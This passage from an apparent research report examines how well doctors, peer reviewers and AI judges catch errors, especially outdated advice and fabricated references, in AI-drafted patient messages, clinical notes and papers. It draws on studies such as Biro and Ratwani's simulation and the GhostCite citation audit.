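A judge without the necessary information can also make a system's answers worse if the system uses its feedback to revise them. In a test of whether answers followed detailed instructions, the original answers met 84% of the requirements. After a model revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, they met only 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, the answers met 87%. A judge that sees none of the task is an extreme case, but answers to factual questions also got worse when the judge saw the question and lacked only the source.

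The researchers work at Hosho, a company, and most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The comparison between judges with and without the source doesn't depend on that theory. It resembles the dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which the reward model also lacked the text it was supposed to judge by. The comparison suggests that AI reviewers, like human ones, need to be given the source.

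### How current the sources were

How far these results apply to outdated claims depends partly on how current the sources were, and some of the studies did not check this. The table shows what each group of reviewers could consult.

| Study | Sources | How current they were |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Web pages that people or the AI found | As current as the search results, whose age nobody recorded |
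| Irons and colleagues | Three articles | Age made no difference, because the article itself decided what was correct |
| Kim and colleagues | Web links collected between July 29 and August 1, 2024 | Collected at most about a month before use |
| Chanda and colleagues | Passages from guidelines and a textbook | Not assessed, and physicians could not see the titles |
| Liu and colleagues | The participant's own web search | As current as the search results |
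| Kumar and colleagues | Documents supplied with each test | Age made no difference, because the documents decided what was correct |

In the two studies that used the document as the standard for correctness, reviewers were checking whether a claim was supported, not whether it was still true. A participant given a 2015 article would have scored a point for accepting a claim that matched it, even if the claim was no longer true. The catch rates of 74% and 81% calculated from Irons and colleagues' results are therefore evidence only about fabricated and unsupported claims.

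Kim and colleagues used recent links, but most of their questions hardly needed them because the answers rarely change. Two examples are how much of the lungs is water and which mammals lay eggs. Their results show what people do with good sources about stable facts, which is probably the easiest case for a reviewer.

Jain and colleagues took their sentences from real answers, so some of the errors may well have been outdated claims, but the researchers did not count these separately. Under their instructions, a claim was accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, so a rater who found only old pages would have followed the instructions correctly by approving an outdated claim. If a fact changed after the trained raters had labelled a sentence, a participant who found the new fact would have disagreed with the label and lost a point for a correct judgment.

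The physicians had the least chance to notice an old source. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the physicians would judge the passages by content rather than reputation. This was reasonable for their question, but it also removed clues a doctor would normally have, such as the textbook's edition. The correct answers came mostly from existing collections of exam questions, which can also go out of date.

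A guideline that a medical body has since withdrawn can fully support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could truly have supported CORA's answers when it was wrong. Their reasoning holds for passages that are merely on the right topic. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, withdrawn guidelines led models to abandon correct answers. A physician who read one carefully and correctly judged that it backed the assistant's advice would have even better grounds for changing a right answer to a wrong one than the physicians in the CORA study had. Chanda and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment comparing evidence that supports an answer, evidence that only matches its topic, evidence that contradicts it and no evidence. Adding a genuine but withdrawn guideline, with and without its date, would show whether doctors can tell it from a current one.

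## What reviewers miss at work

Most experiments with reviewers did not include outdated claims, but one simulation of everyday medical work did. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe how 20 primary-care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors, one of which was outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.

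### Four errors in 18 drafts

The doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study for clinicians. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. One draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five doctors flagged that error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. These figures imply that about 13 doctors missed each of the other three errors.

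| Error in the draft | What would reveal it | Doctors who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a medication name | The draft itself, read closely | About 13 of 20 |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | The current guidance, or having heard of the change | About 13 of 20 |
| Urgency of a possible blood clot misstated | The patient's message and medical knowledge | About 13 of 20 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis overlooked | The patient's message and medical knowledge | 15 of 20 |

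The catch rate for the outdated vaccination advice was about 35%. With only 20 doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 57%, and one piece of advice can't represent outdated claims in general. Still, the rate is close to that in a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where members of the public without sources caught 25% to 32% of small invented errors.

About as many doctors missed the typo, which they could have spotted without keeping up with recent guidance. Hurried reading may therefore explain many of the misses, including some on vaccination. The figures don't separate doctors who believed the old advice from those who skimmed past it. Medical Economics doesn't report whether the doctors could look anything up during the exercise, but for the blood clot and the sick child, they could compare the draft with the patient's message.

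Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. How often doctors edit drafts is therefore a poor measure of how often they catch errors.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If errors are rarer in real work than the study's 4 in 18, doctors could become even less watchful.

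Biro and Ratwani propose that software highlight the critical parts of a draft, such as medication names. Highlighting might have exposed the typo, but it would help with outdated advice only if the doctor checked the current guidance. It would do little for the missed ketoacidosis, because software can't highlight a warning that isn't in the draft.

### Drafts in daily use

Outside a simulation, doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three hospital pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of GPT-4's drafts. In the second pilot, staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large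 health system in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The drafting tool there wrote a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

These records look more reassuring than the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. But none of these figures shows how many errors reached patients. Doctors may discard a draft because it is too long or has the wrong tone, without noticing that it also contains outdated advice. The drafts they keep are the ones they found convincing, and those could still contain outdated advice.

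Careful checking can also take more time than the draft saves. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-drafted replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors. Doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A busy doctor can avoid the extra work by ignoring the draft or checking it less.

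Outdated advice can enter a draft through a hospital's own records. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* describes models trained on replies stored at one American medical centre. The researchers acknowledge that those replies can't reflect guideline changes after March 7, 2023. A doctor who reviews such a draft may be reading advice that they or their colleagues used to give, which would make it look familiar as well as plausible.

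Doctors don't always recognise machine-written text. In one experiment, six cancer specialists edited GPT-4's replies to invented patients without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that in 31% of cases they believed a person had written the model's reply. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to Hu and colleagues.

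### Notes on a case the doctor remembers

A doctor checking a medical note may remember the case or conversation it is based on, which is an advantage over checking general advice. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors write discharge notes for 50 real cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, the doctors edited a model's drafts for the same cases.

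One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this claim, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error is not enough to estimate a rate, but the result is far better than in the patient-message simulation. These doctors had written up the case themselves about an hour earlier.

Six drafts left something out. To judge how much this mattered, Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes that doctors had written without help and found that 21 left out the same items. They take this as a sign that the missing details were not critical. It may also mean that the doctors would not have noticed the omissions in a draft, since many hadn't thought to include those details themselves. The audit counted corrections only for the invented procedure, so it gives no catch rate for omissions.

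The doctors took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note with a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds without one. Three other emergency doctors, who didn't know how each note was written, then rated correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. The unedited drafts averaged 4.45, the edited ones 4.38 and the notes written without help 4.20. The raters agreed only weakly about correctness, so the gap between 4.45 and 4.38 means little. But the ratings provide no evidence that review made the drafts more correct overall.

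AI scribes, which draft a note from a recorded consultation, similarly rely on the doctor's memory. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI-assisted clinical records. They conclude that omissions may be harder to identify than false statements, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Reported rates suggest that models invent about 1.5% of the sentences in a note and leave out about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript. Of the inventions, 44% were classed as major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

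Review can work well on some drafts. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard speech often produces text odd enough to notice, which outdated advice seldom does. In one of O'Kane and colleagues' dental examples, speech recognition changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

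Biro and Ratwani also tested scribes, using scripts based on 11 real consultations. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes, and most were omissions. Doctors needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, which describes a 44-note test of the same design, the residents who had read the doctor's lines also searched the drafts for errors. They had just spoken the words, so they were better placed to find errors than a doctor who signs a day's notes in the evening.

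Whether omissions are the most common error depends partly on who does the audit. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes with a panel of two AI models, each told to refute every suspected error it could. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors the panel confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Changing only the panel's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Working alone with the same strict instruction, one model found a failure in 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other in 54.8%.

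Doctors' own reports of routine use are even less precise. In a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*. While 41% corrected nearly all of what the software produced, 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Doctors who correct little may have an accurate scribe or may read less carefully, and doctors can't report errors they overlooked.

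We can learn little about outdated claims from these audits, because they compare a note with what somebody said or did. If a doctor gives a patient last year's vaccination advice and the note records it accurately, an auditor who has the transcript will mark the note correct.

### References that nobody could have read

In academic publishing, a reviewer can test a reference by searching for it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, did this for about 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers, which eight leading conferences on AI and computer security published between 2020 and 2025. Their software worked in three steps:

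1. It extracted the title of each reference and looked for it in bibliographic databases, then on the open web.
2. It scored the closest title it found from 0 to 1, according to how many characters would have to change to make the two identical.
3. It flagged the reference if the score was not above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title.

The software flagged 2,530 references, and a team of 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand. More than half, 1,301, were valid, and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. In 136 of these, the cited work existed but the reference had the wrong title or other incorrect details. The other 603 were "ghost citations", which the team could not trace to any work. They appeared in 486 papers, or 0.86% of the total.

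A ghost citation doesn't prove that an author used AI. One paper from a 2022 security conference cites an article that isn't in the proceedings of the other conference it names. Xu and colleagues suspect that some other untraceable references point to internal or restricted documents. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers already had an invalid reference, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish the cause.

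Some of the 2025 examples look machine-made. One paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, where both the title and the author names are generic. Models seem especially prone to invent recent references. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models produce citations, about 28% of those dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. Most 2025 papers probably appeared too late for the models to have learned them. A model asked for something newer than its training data can therefore give a fabricated answer as well as an outdated one.

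Nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist, but authors and reviewers can search for its title. Many don't. Xu and colleagues received 94 valid responses to a survey of researchers:

- 41.5% copied reference entries into their papers without checking them.
- 13 of the 75 who used AI tools cited papers that the AI had suggested without reading them.
- 23 of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.
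- 24 of those 30 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

The survey was small and people may understate their own carelessness, but the archive supports its findings. Sixteen papers cite the well-known study *AugMix* under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake to a website's "cite" button, which supplies that title. The study was real and easy to open, and checking its first page would have revealed the error. Most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues likewise never opened the links under an assistant's answers.

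Peer reviewers have some excuse for not checking every reference. A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and finding 40 of them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes, on top of the time needed to judge the research. Most respondents (91.5%) also held authors, rather than reviewers, primarily responsible for the accuracy of citations.

Using a model to check references isn't yet a solution. One model that Xu and colleagues tested caught all 50 invalid references in a trial but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. In the archive, where about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, a model with that false alarm rate would flag roughly 2,600 valid references for every invalid one. Ordinary database searches did much better. Of the respondents, 70.2% strongly supported building such checks into submission systems.

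A search like this accepts any real study, even one that later research has overturned, so the results don't show how often published papers repeat outdated claims.

### Why the records favour invented errors

Court filings have the same bias. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opposing side and the judge both have a strong reason to look it up. A search that finds nothing immediately raises suspicion, and the filing remains as evidence, as it did for the two lawyers fined in 2023. If a lawyer relies on *Chevron* instead, the search finds a genuine opinion, and even an opponent who spots the mistake may assume the lawyer made it without AI.

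Court records don't include errors that lawyers catch before filing. There may be many of these, given how often even specialised legal research tools hallucinated in the 2024 audit. Similarly, the GhostCite archive contains only the references that got past the authors and reviewers. Calculating a catch rate from published errors requires knowing how many errors were in the drafts.

What ends up in a record depends on three things:

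recorded errors = errors in the drafts × (1 − catch rate) × share of the remaining errors that somebody later traces

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 fabricated claims and 100 outdated ones. Reviewers catch 50% of the fabricated claims and 20% of the outdated ones, the invented rates from an earlier example. Of the claims reviewers miss, people later discover 60% of the fabricated ones, because a search can expose them, but only 5% of the outdated ones.

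| | Fabricated | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 100 | 100 |
| Left after review | 50 | 80 |
| Later traced and recorded | 30 | 4 |

Someone who studied only the recorded errors would find that 88% were fabricated. In fact, 62% of the errors left after review were outdated.

Workplaces could correct this bias by recording what reviewers find, but reviewers have little time for it. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and could report errors in a questionnaire. They evaluated 356 of the notes, or 4.7%, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. If they mostly chose notes with obvious problems or notes from quiet days, the sample would not represent the rest.

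Software can save every edit automatically, but someone still has to work out why the reviewer made each one. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes clinicians changing drafts to correct errors, restore missing details, follow the conventions of their specialty and satisfy billing rules. A reviewer may delete a sentence because it is false or only because it is too long.

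Tracing an outdated claim takes even more information. To find out how often old vaccination advice reaches patients, a hospital would need the AI's draft, the message the doctor sent, the date it was sent, and the guidance in force at the time. With only the draft and the message, an auditor would see that the doctor had approved a clear and sensible reply, but could miss that the advice was out of date.
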